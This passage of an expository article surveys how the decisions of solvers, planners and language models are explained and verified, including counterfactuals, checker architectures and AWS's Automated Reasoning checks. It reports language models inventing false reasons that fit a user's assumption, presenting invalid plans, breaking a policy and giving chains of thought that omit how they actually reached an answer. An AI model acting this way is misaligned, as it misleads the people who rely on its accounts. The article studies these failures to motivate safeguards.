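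Khan also found that his explanations stayed the same when he changed the solver's random seed. That is reassuring for anyone who asks for an explanation more than once, but it doesn't show that each order had only one conflict. A program that tests the constraints in a fixed order will return the same IIS every time, even if others exist.

The number of IISs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so listing them all is rarely practical. One option is to show the smallest. Lera-Leri and colleagues report that CPLEX, a commercial solver, usually returns the smallest IIS but doesn't guarantee it. Even the smallest may be hard to follow. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) searches for the set with the lowest cost under a chosen measure, which could give a higher cost to constraints that a layperson would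 not understand. *The KB paradigm and its application to interactive configuration* (2016) instead shows one conflict and lets the user ask again after resolving it. This is honest as long as the user knows that other conflicts may remain.

### What would have to change

A refused customer often cares less about the conflict than about how to get a different decision. For an optimiser, a counterfactual explanation starts from a property that someone wants the solution to have and finds a change to the inputs that would make such a solution optimal. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which starts from a change in the inputs and works out its effect. The dual prices are part of sensitivity analysis.

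The lender in the earlier example has a budget of 10,000 and requests for 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000, with expected profits of 500, 450 and 300. It approves the 6,000 and 4,000 loans for an expected profit of 800. The best selection that includes the 5,000 loan has an expected profit of 750, so the lender would expect to earn 50 less by approving it. What would have to change for that applicant to get her loan?

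If her expected profit were 500 instead of 450, the lender could earn 800 with or without her, and the solver might pick either selection. At 501, every optimal selection would include her. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) call a change *weak* if at least one optimal solution has the desired property and *strong* if all of them do. An applicant who makes a weak change may do everything the lender asked and still be rejected, because the solver may pick an optimal selection without her.

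An explanation based on the budget is stranger. If the lender had 9,999 euros instead of 10,000, it could not afford the 6,000 and 4,000 loans together. The best selection would then be the 5,000 and 4,000 loans, so she would get hers. The lender could truthfully tell her, "We would have approved you if we had had one euro less to lend," and no smaller change to the budget is possible in whole euros. She would be right to find this absurd. The explanation shows that her refusal depended on how the requests happened to fit together, but she can't act on it.

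A useful counterfactual therefore has to meet further conditions. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists *actionability*, meaning the person can feasibly make the change, and *plausibility*, meaning the changed values are realistic. Khan restricts the search to settings that an operator controls, such as the acceptable cloud cover, and gives each change a penalty. The loan applicant would also have got her loan if the person who wanted 6,000 had not applied, and this may be the obvious counterfactual. But she can't act on it, and the lender may object to telling her about another customer, as the company in the Austrian credit-score case could.

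A formally valid change can also be useless in practice. In an example from *OptiRepair* (2026), an analyst relaxes a capacity limit to make a supply-chain problem solvable. The solver then finds an answer in which one stage orders ten times what it can physically handle.

Finding the smallest change is hard because the search has to solve an optimisation problem for every change it considers. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that deciding whether any suitable change exists belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than integer programs, even if only one constraint may change. Their methods found optimal counterfactuals for selection problems with up to 40 items in a few hours. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) replaces the exact search with an approximation that uses decision trees trained on randomly generated inputs.

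Checking a proposed change is much easier. The lender changes the input and solves the problem twice, once with the applicant's loan required and once with it excluded. The change is weak if the results are equal and strong if the lender earns more with her loan. With a budget of 9,999, the lender earns 750 with her loan and 500 without it, so the change is strong. This check can show that a change doesn't work, but it can't show that no smaller change would work.

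### An explanation does not justify the objective

The resident beside plant A might accept every number in the operator's answer and still object. The operator assumes it should minimise the cost of generation, and its objective doesn't include the smoke from A. Khan's explanations have the same limit, since he claims only that they are sound with respect to the solver's constraints.

A counterfactual can show the resident how high the damage from A would have to be valued to change the schedule. If the operator counted more than 30 euros of damage for each megawatt-hour from A, and none for B, A would become the more expensive plant, so B would run at full capacity and A would supply only 50 MW. The schedule is therefore defensible only if the extra damage from A is worth no more than 30 euros per megawatt-hour. A solver cannot determine whether that is true, but the resident could take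 the figure to a regulator or a public meeting.

Engelhardt and colleagues describe a similar case in disaster relief, where officials ask why their region has no supply depot. They might learn that the region would have had one if its population were 5% higher and its transport time 3% shorter. The officials can then see that the planners favour large populations and short journeys, and may reply that a depot should go to the places hardest to reach.

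### Correcting the user's picture of the world

Sometimes a person objects to a plan because she has the facts wrong. Suppose a planner sends a truck to London through Calais, which takes 7 hours, because the route through Dieppe takes 9. A dispatcher asks why the truck doesn't go through Dieppe. She thinks the journey from Dieppe to London takes 4 hours instead of 7, which would make that route 6 hours in total. She also thinks the drive to Calais takes 4 hours instead of 3, which would make the Calais route 8 hours.

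An explainer could correct both mistakes, but one is enough. Once she knows that the journey from Dieppe takes 7 hours, she will think that the Dieppe route takes 9 hours in total and the Calais route takes 8, so she will agree with the plan. If the explainer corrected only the drive to Calais, she would still think the Dieppe route was faster, at 6 hours compared with 7. In this approach, called *model reconciliation*, the explainer looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's environment model that makes the plan the best one according to that model.

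The method requires a record or a good guess of what the user believes, and it assumes that the planner's model of the environment is correct. If the dispatcher knows about a new, faster ferry from Dieppe, the planner's model is wrong, and an explanation that contradicts her would be worse than none. A good interface should therefore let her answer "No, it takes four" and run the planner again.

### When the goals cannot all be met

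In other cases, the user understands the world correctly but wants more than any plan can deliver. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so those two goals conflict and the parent has to give up one of them.

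Suppose the match also leaves no time for shopping. A parent who has seen only the first conflict might cancel dinner and then find that the plan still fails. A *correction* is a minimal set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, so it must include at least one goal from every conflict. Here the parent can give up either the match alone or both dinner and shopping. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) describes the same relation between conflicts and corrections for logical statements in general.

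Corrections are often more useful than conflicts because they present the actual choice, but there can be too many to read. The main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, so the researchers used a language model to select and summarise them.

### LLMxMIP and the graph of reasons

LLMxMIP, the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, also uses a language model to put a solver's result into words. One of its two test problems is to plan a bachelor's degree that gives a student the skills for a chosen job. In one plan, Programming Fundamentals is in semester 2, and the student asks why it is not in semester 4. The IIS contains eight constraints besides the request, and together they make this argument:

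1. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, which means semesters 1, 3 and 5.
2. The student must first take Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming, which run only in spring.
3. Programming Fundamentals must come before either of those, and the student can take it only once.
4. If she takes it in semester 4, the next spring course is in semester 6, and no autumn semester is left for Operating Systems Programming.

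A solver returns the eight constraints as an unordered list of formulas. LLMxMIP uses an expert-written template, such as "Subject u is compulsory", to turn each formula into a sentence. It then links any two constraints that share a decision variable. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result a *graph of reasons* and prove that it is always connected. If it split into separate pieces, each piece could be satisfied on its own, and because the pieces share no variables, their solutions could be combined to satisfy every constraint, so there would be no conflict. The language model receives the question, the plan and a text version of the graph, and writes the explanation.

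The degree-planning test used a real computing degree from Western Sydney University, with 82 subjects and 118 possible jobs. The other test, on project scheduling, used 1,440 benchmark cases, each with 30, 60 or 90 activities that share limited resources. Using 130 questions, the researchers compared the explanations OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote when given the graph with those it wrote when given only the list of reasons.

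| | Degree plans, with graph | Degree plans, list only | Projects, with graph | Projects, list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Average length in words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Estimated years of education needed | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The graph made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons, because GPT-4o mentioned nearly all of them without it. It helped most when there were five to ten. The last row of the table gives the score from a standard readability formula based on sentence and word length. A score near 21 is discouraging for a text meant for bachelor's students, although long words in course titles may partly explain it.

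The missing reasons matter more than a score of 84% might suggest, because every member of an IIS is needed to prove the conclusion. If the text leaves out that Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, the student can reasonably answer that she will skip it. The abstract also claims that the graph reduces errors, but the reported comparison covers only completeness, readability and length, none of which counts false statements.

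The clearest evidence about errors is a single example. The student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 3. The solver finds no conflict, so LLMxMIP can tell her that semester 3 would be just as good. GPT-4o, given only the plan and the course data, replied that semester 3 would break the prerequisites of other subjects. This was a false reason that fit her question's assumption that semester 3 would be worse. The researchers chose GPT-4o in March 2025, and newer language models may make this mistake less often, but the solver's check means the explanation doesn't have to depend on that.

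Finding the conflicts was usually quick. For degree plans it took about a hundredth of a second, roughly as long as finding the plan. For projects the median was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to find the schedule, and more than three-quarters of the conflicts took less than a minute. Some kinds of question took far longer, and Lera-Leri and colleagues don't yet know why. These times exclude the language model, which would account for most of the wait on a degree plan. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on students.

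### Do conversational explanations help people plan?

Fouilhé and colleagues did test theirs on users. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon by choosing among the 19 goals, each worth points. One group of 65 picked questions from a menu and received answers from fixed templates. The other 66 could type questions freely or click on suggested ones. GPT-4.1-mini translated their questions into a formal language and the answers back into English. Both groups had access to the same conflicts and corrections.

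People with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but they did not plan significantly better. They averaged 20.8 out of 27 points, compared with 20.5 for the menu group, and ten of them reached the maximum, compared with nine. Those who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, while the menu group showed no such pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that the conversation helps people who use it heavily. It may equally be that more diligent people both asked more questions and planned better.

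A fluent explanation can feel more helpful without leading to better decisions, at least on one task with users who were not professional planners. Many studies measure only users' impressions of the explanations. For example, in *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) had 32 people rate the tone, detail and format of explanations that language models wrote for robots' plans, but did not ask whether the explanations were faithful.

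### What a language model can lose in the wording

When a language model only puts the answer into words, the solver still determines which constraints conflict. Another program can check that those constraints cannot all be satisfied together and that removing any one makes the rest satisfiable. The model's text may still misstate the conflict, but it can be compared with the solver's record. There is no such record when a language model explains its own decision.

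A program can misread the question before passing it to the solver. If it reads the resident's "only 80 MW from A" as "at least 80", it will answer that the schedule already does what she wants. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. In most of the other nine, the system asked for clarification it didn't need or skipped a calculation that the question required. Their interface shows users how it has interpreted a question before it answers, so they can object.

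The answer can then omit reasons or become vague. Given only the list for the semester 4 question, GPT-4o mentioned three of the eight reasons and wrote that university rules "may restrict when certain subjects can be taken", although the list included the exact rule that two of the courses run only in spring and a third only in autumn. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether their language model summarised the conflicts correctly, which they considered outside their study's scope.

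Khan's rule is that the wording may rephrase or reorder the solver's findings but must not add to them. The rule is good, but a program cannot easily enforce it on free text. An easier safeguard is to print the template sentences for the whole IIS beneath the language model's paragraph, so that readers can check the paragraph against them. Somebody still has to check the templates, because if an expert has labelled a constraint wrongly, the list and the paragraph will contain the same error.

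## Getting a guarantee for a language model's decision

When a language model makes a decision itself, instead of putting a solver's decision into words, it lacks most of what the guarantees for optimisers and planners depend on.

### What is missing when a language model decides alone

Apart from rounding and programming errors, an optimiser can't return a schedule that breaks its constraints. A language model can receive the same constraints in its instructions, but they only influence the probabilities of the words that follow. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a ranked list of tasks for a search-and-rescue drone. In one test, an injured civilian wanted the drone to stay, but the drone had just detected another civilian whom nobody had checked on. Checking on the second civilian ranked higher, but Claude recommended staying with the first. It summarised the ranking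 correctly at the end of the same conversation, so the information was available but did not determine its choice.

A language model doesn't choose each answer by optimising a defined objective, as an optimiser does. Its training had an objective, such as predicting text or earning good ratings, but that objective shaped the model's weights and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular answer. There is therefore no objective for which the answer could be claimed to be optimal.

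The model's answer also comes without a certificate. A chain of thought is not one, though it may look like one, because no simple program can confirm that ordinary sentences are true or that they produced the answer.

Finally, the same input can lead to different outputs. Suppose the next word decides a loan application, and the language model gives "approved" a probability of 55% and "refused" 45%. If the system draws the word with those probabilities, the same applicant gets the loan in about 55 runs out of 100. Setting the *temperature*, T, below 1 makes the draw less random by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.1, the odds become (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so about 12% of runs still end in a refusal. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most probable word.

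Even at a temperature of zero, rounding can change a language model's output. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on how the terms are grouped. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and computes them in parallel, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Language models usually run at a much lower precision than in this example, so the differences are larger. If "approved" and "refused" are nearly tied, such a difference can reverse their order. A reversal early in a long chain of thought can change everything after it.

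An operator who fixes the random seed, the software and the order of the arithmetic can make a decision repeatable, which helps an auditor. But a repeatable decision may still be wrong, and it may change if the same application is reworded.

### What neural-network verification can prove

A language model computes the probabilities of the next word with a fixed function from numbers to numbers, so in principle people can prove properties of that function. *Neural-network verification* tries to prove that a network f has a property ψ at every input x in a region X. The most studied property is *local robustness*. If a classifier labels an image correctly, a proof of local robustness shows that it gives the same label to every image within a small distance ε of that image.

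This small example is adapted from *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. We want to prove that z ≤ 3.

The cheapest method tracks a range for each value. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z lies between −4 and 4, which doesn't settle the matter. In fact z = 2x₁, so it never exceeds 2, but the method has lost the connection between y₁ and y₂. A better method keeps formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of ranges. Another option is to split the region, as in branch and bound:

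1. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then y₁ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 1, so z ≤ 3.
2. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, then y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 2, so z ≤ 3.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, such as replacing negative values with zero. With those steps the problem is NP-complete, and the known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete methods are faster and still sound, but they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. Bounds can loosen quickly as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for some inner layers to save memory, which moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

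Memory is the other limit. For a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, computing the bounds took 27 gigabytes on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the memory needed on each GPU by splitting the work between two GPUs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which researchers compare their verification tools. The benchmarks include small collision-avoidance networks and a small vision transformer, which has the same basic architecture as a language model. They also include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the tools can't necessarily settle every question about a network in the competition. Each question has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark add up to at most six hours. Llama 405B, a language model from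 2024, has about 3,000 times as many weights as VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

The 2026 successor to the competition's specification language can express properties that involve several runs of a network, which the old language could not. Monotonicity is one such property, because it compares a network's outputs for two different inputs.

Even a finished proof may not exactly cover the network as it runs, because many verification tools assume exact arithmetic. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers began requiring a counterexample to pass a check without a tolerance, on one fixed version of the software, before it could overrule another tool's proof. They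 concede that borderline cases may come out differently in other setups.

A faster verifier would not be enough to prove that a language model makes good loan decisions. For an image classifier, X is a range for each pixel and ψ is "the score for this label is the highest". For the lender, X might be "every letter from an applicant who can afford the loan" and ψ might be "the reply approves it", but nobody has a formula for either.

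Defining X by length instead makes it enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ inputs of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the language model would have to try them all in the worst case. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs whose structure a formula can describe.

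Local robustness also does not guarantee a good decision. It means that similar inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. And some small edits ought to reverse the decision, such as changing "can" to "cannot" in a letter.

### High scores without a guarantee

Language models can be very good at tasks with a precise specification. In the 2026 version of their planning study, Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks, so that no language model could have seen them during training. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one attempt at each and solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, Gemini still solved 231. The plan validator VAL checked every plan.

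Progress has been fast. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that only about 3% of the plans from language models of that time ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 new tasks.

Gemini's score measures its ability but doesn't make it sound, because only VAL's check separates the 245 valid plans from the other answers. The score also counts missing and invalid plans alike as failures, so an operator can't tell from the 115 failures how often Gemini presented an invalid plan as a solution. This matters in practice because somebody may carry out an invalid plan, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing.

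In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) recorded two kinds of failure separately for nine language models released up to February 2025. OpenAI's o1 was one of the two best, solving 63% of 93 tasks. It sometimes returned no plan because it had concluded, with no way of proving it, that no solution existed. In other cases it returned a plan that failed, and overall only 73% of its planned steps could be carried out. Newer language models do much better, but a higher score does not prove that a model is right when it concludes that a task has no solution.

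The score doesn't show that Gemini is complete either. An operator could rerun a language model until VAL accepts a plan. If the settings never rule out any fragment of text, every possible plan has some tiny chance of appearing, so the loop would eventually produce a valid plan if one exists. A program that types at random would eventually produce one too, and with either program the loop would never end if the task has no solution.

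An operator with a validator can run the language model and the planner side by side and use any plan the validator accepts.

### What 300 successful tests support

The lender has no validator for good loan decisions, but it can test the language model on applications whose correct answers it knows. Suppose it runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, the chance is 4.9%, so the lender can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

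The bound is roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The lender would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

As with the autonomous car's million miles, the bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. It stops applying if applicants learn that a certain phrase helps and start using it, or if the provider replaces the language model. It also fails if the lender revises its instructions after each mistake and tests again on the same 300 applications, because the lender has then fitted the instructions to those applications.

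Like the lender's limit on wrongful refusals, this bound applies to an average, so all the failures may fall on one group. If 1% of applicants write in Polish and the language model wrongly refuses all of them, there is again a 4.9% chance that 300 random applications include none in Polish and the test misses the problem. The lender would have to test that group separately, and each further group it thinks of would need its own test.

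### Three ways to combine a language model with a checker

A stronger guarantee has to come from another program. There are three common arrangements:

| The language model's part | What is still guaranteed | What people have to trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes an answer, which a checker accepts or rejects | Every accepted answer meets the specification | The specification, the checker and the facts it reads | No proposal passes, or the specification lacks a condition |
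| Writes the formal problem, which a solver answers | The answer is correct for the problem as written, and may be optimal | The solver and the translation into formulas | The solver gives the right answer to the wrong problem |
| Writes a program, which a verifier checks before anyone uses it | Every decision of the program meets the specification | The specification, the verifier and whatever supplies the program's inputs | The verifier finds no proof, or the inputs are wrong |

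### Checking what a language model proposes

The planning study used the first arrangement, with VAL as the checker. This arrangement works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and the soundness of accepted answers does not depend on how reliable the language model is.

But the checker has to be sound. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, notes that if the checker is itself a trained neural network, its soundness is only probabilistic. A second language model that reviews the first one's answers may catch many mistakes, but its approval doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

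Winikoff's study also shows what a simple checker could do in customer service. In a benchmark called τ²-bench, a language model acts for an airline, following a policy written in English, while another plays the customer. Winikoff read 50 published conversations with the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, of which the benchmark counted seven as failures:

- In two, it mishandled requests that the policy forbade. It wrongly judged that a booking was less than 24 hours old because it compared only the dates and ignored the times. It also changed a basic economy booking, which nobody may change.
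- In one, it failed to cancel a flight that the policy allowed the customer to cancel.
- In two, it handed the customer to a human agent without needing to.
- In one, it apparently cancelled three flights instead of two.
- In one, the benchmark's own answer seems to contradict the policy.

Winikoff concludes that a separate module could easily prevent the errors in applying the policy. This is clearly right for the two forbidden requests. The booking system could refuse a cancellation under the 24-hour rule unless the booking was made no more than 24 hours earlier. It should take the booking time and the current time from its own records, since customers in these tests sometimes make false claims.

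But a program that only checks actions would miss the wrongful refusal, because there was no action to check. It might also miss the extra cancellation if the policy allowed it, since the policy doesn't specify which flights this customer wanted to cancel. To prevent wrongful refusals, an airline has to check refusals too, which means working out what each customer is entitled to.

### Letting a language model write the problem

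In the second arrangement, the language model turns a description into variables, constraints and an objective. Laura Sanità of Bocconi University argues that this step used to keep many organisations from using optimisation, because it requires expertise in both the mathematics and the application. Language models have become much better at it and can now correct some of their own formulations by running the solver. She writes that the resulting systems act optimally or near-optimally, but this is true only for the problem as the language model formulated it.

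Suppose the language model translates the lender's rule, "income at least three times the repayment", into r ≥ 3m instead of m ≥ 3r, where m is the income and r is the repayment. For an applicant with an income of 2,700 and a repayment of 1,000, the wrong formula gives a refusal, which happens to be right. It would also refuse nearly everybody else, so somebody would soon notice. If the language model writes m > 3r, only applicants whose income is exactly three times the repayment get the wrong result, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years. A solver would apply either formula correctly, so it wouldn't detect the mistake in the translation.

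In the family-planning experiment, GPT-4.1-mini got nine of 100 questions wrong. The error rate for longer documents is harder to measure because there is often no agreed correct version to compare with.

One safeguard is to translate the text several times and have a solver compare the results. If one translation has m ≥ 3r and another has m > 3r, the solver can return a case on which they differ, such as m = 3,000 and r = 1,000, and a person can decide that case. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied this method to requirements for medical devices and found that it exposed hidden ambiguities. The method can't expose a mistake that every translation shares.

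*FOL-Proof* (2026) attempts to certify the translation itself. Its program derives possible readings of an English sentence by linguistic analysis and certifies a formula if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. The certificate is sound only if every reading the program derives is permissible. Even then, if the sentence is ambiguous, the certified reading may not be the one the writer meant.

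### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that combines the first two arrangements. A solver checks a chatbot's answer against the company's policy, but language models translate both the answer and the policy into logic. AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

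AWS researchers described the system in a paper. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported "soundness" above 99%. An, Bayless and colleagues, in another version of the paper under the same title, give detailed results and call the system ARc. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which experts at the company can review and correct.
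2. Three language models separately translate the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver compares the translations. By default, all three have to agree.
4. The solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. If it does, the verdict is "Valid". If the answer could be true or false, the solver returns an example of each.

In one example, a park charges 50 dollars for entry, or 37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a 10-dollar fee for using a discount. They can also buy credits. Each credit costs 60 cents and counts as a dollar towards up to half the price, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A visitor over 65 with 35.40 dollars asks the chatbot whether she can get in during the low season, and it answers that she can't.

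The solver found that she could buy 15 credits for 9 dollars and pay 35.34 dollars in total, which makes the chatbot's answer wrong. The answer looks right if one considers only the price without credits, which is 35.75 dollars. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly judged the answer to be valid.

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. In 377 of them, the answer was correct. They ran each case three times because language model outputs vary, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the automatic translations of the policies. The table compares ARc with a language model acting as a judge and with two older systems that also translate text into logic.

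| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of correct answers approved | "Soundness" | Failures to formalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% | 5 |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% | 1 |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% | not applicable |
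| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 99.9% | 696 |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 13.6% | 18.6% | 98.0% | 1,149 |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the fraction of decisions that are wrong approvals, so ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%. In logic, a sound procedure makes no wrong approvals. As An and colleagues acknowledge, their measure rewards abstention, so a program that never approves anything scores 100%.

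They chose it because companies with thousands of conversations a day reasonably want to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval. But the figure depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The system approved 1.8% of the wrong answers in the test, so if every answer were wrong, its soundness would fall to about 98.2%. A customer who has just received an approved answer needs to know instead what share of approvals were wrong, which was 5.6%.

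AWS's announcements don't define "accuracy". The word usually means the share of all verdicts that were right, and by that measure the paper's figure for ARc is 42.4%. Rejecting every answer would have scored 33%. Most of ARc's errors were correct answers that it declined to approve, which a company can pass to a human agent. Still, most buyers would expect something very different from "up to 99% accuracy".

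The ten wrong approvals probably came from faulty translations of the policy or the answer, or from errors in the test labels, rather than from the solver's logic. They may involve as few as four cases, since three runs of the same case count separately.

With one translation, ARc's results were almost the same as the judge's, so translating the text into logic did not by itself make approvals more reliable on these unreviewed policies. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals, but it also cut correct ones by nearly half.

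The logic did seem to help when a language model revised its answers until the checker approved them. The test included 14 questions that the documents could not answer, so any approval was a mistake. After up to ten revisions, ARc approved one of the 14 answers, the judge with three verdicts approved nine, and three other methods that rely on a language model's judgement approved all 14. Repeated revision can produce an answer that the checker wrongly approves, instead of a correct one.

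Human review of the rules helped too. Ryanair's refund policy says that passengers who don't take a flight that operated generally get no refund. In a small study of the policy, the automatic translation made this a rule without exceptions. The resulting rule contradicted another, which granted refunds to passengers whom the airline had refused to board, and the solver reported the conflict. After several person-hours of corrections, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers and no wrong ones, compared with 11 correct and two wrong before. That is encouraging, but 20 approvals without a mistake only show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of approvals are wrong. Even that bound is doubtful, because only about a third of the tests were kept separate from the review.

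AWS is more careful in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. The product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, explains that a "Valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. A student who writes that he may hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note might get that verdict if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The product also only returns findings and doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to send an answer.

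### Letting a language model write the program

In the third arrangement, the language model writes the decision rule before the first decision. If it writes the loan rule as a short program that approves when m ≥ 3r, the two-line proof of monotonicity applies to that program at every income. The lender can read the program and run it for years, and the same numbers always give the same result. None of this holds if the language model decides each application itself, even if it applies the same rule nearly every time.

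As Winikoff notes, this only works if the decisions don't require language skills while the system is running. An airline's chatbot needs those skills to interpret customers' messages. The lender can use a form, but if it wants to accept letters, a language model will have to extract the income from each one. The theorem then covers only what the program does with the extracted number. If the language model reads a yearly income of 3,000 as a monthly one, the program will follow its rules correctly and approve a loan that the applicant can't afford.

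Sometimes a small amount of surrounding code can provide the guarantee without any proof about the program itself. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had language models write Python programs that choose the next action in a planning task. The language model writes one program for each domain, such as package delivery, and the program then handles any number of tasks in that domain. The surrounding code, called a *wrapper*, works in three steps:

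1. It lists the actions whose preconditions hold in the current state.
2. It asks the program to choose one. If the program crashes or picks an action that isn't on the list, the wrapper picks one from the list at random.
3. It applies the action, and returns the plan only if the goal now holds. Otherwise it starts again from the new state.

Every action in a returned plan was possible when the wrapper applied it, and the last one reached the goal, so the plan is valid whatever the language model wrote. Chen and colleagues describe this as soundness without an external verifier. In effect, the wrapper makes the same checks as a plan validator, but during planning. People have to trust the wrapper and the PDDL description, but not the program.

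The wrapper can't make the program useful, though. A program that drives the truck back and forth between Paris and London without loading the package always chooses a possible action but never delivers anything.

Chen and colleagues also obtained completeness by combining the generated code with a search. The language model writes a heuristic, which only affects the order in which the search explores the states. A heuristic can return infinity to mark a state as a dead end, and a mistaken infinity could make the search discard the only solution. The wrapper therefore replaces infinity with a large finite number, so the search postpones such states instead of discarding them. This makes the search complete when there are finitely many states. The plan it finds may not be optimal, because the language model's heuristic can overestimate the distance to the goal.

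## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons explain its decision

Suppose the lender's language model outputs "Her income is 2,700. Three times the repayment is 3,000. So we refuse." The arithmetic is correct, but that doesn't show that the shortfall caused the refusal. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to experiment, for example by raising the income to see whether the decision changes.

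Many researchers rely on a language model's stated reasons without testing them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

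### Four criteria

Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for a faithful chain of thought:

- *Causal relevance*: each step affects the answer. If the language model would still refuse after someone changed "2,700" to "3,700" in its reasoning, that step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the stated reasoning. This fails if the language model was going to refuse because of the applicant's address and the arithmetic only rationalises the refusal.
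- *Completeness*: the text includes every factor that was critical to the answer. This fails if income and address both mattered and the text mentions only income.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Completeness and soundness are properties of a piece of text here, not of a solver or planner.

Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, because a language model can reason badly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. The first position makes more sense. Suppose a language model refuses somebody with an income of 3,500 because it miscalculates the required income, three times 1,000, as 4,000. A chain of thought that contains this mistake is a faithful account of a bad decision, and it shows the lender exactly what went wrong.

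An explanation can be complete without listing every internal computation, but important omissions can be impossible to see. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it did this, the model described the school method of carrying digits. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had also used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. The answer and the described method were both correct, so nobody could have found the omission by reading the text.

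### Planting a hint

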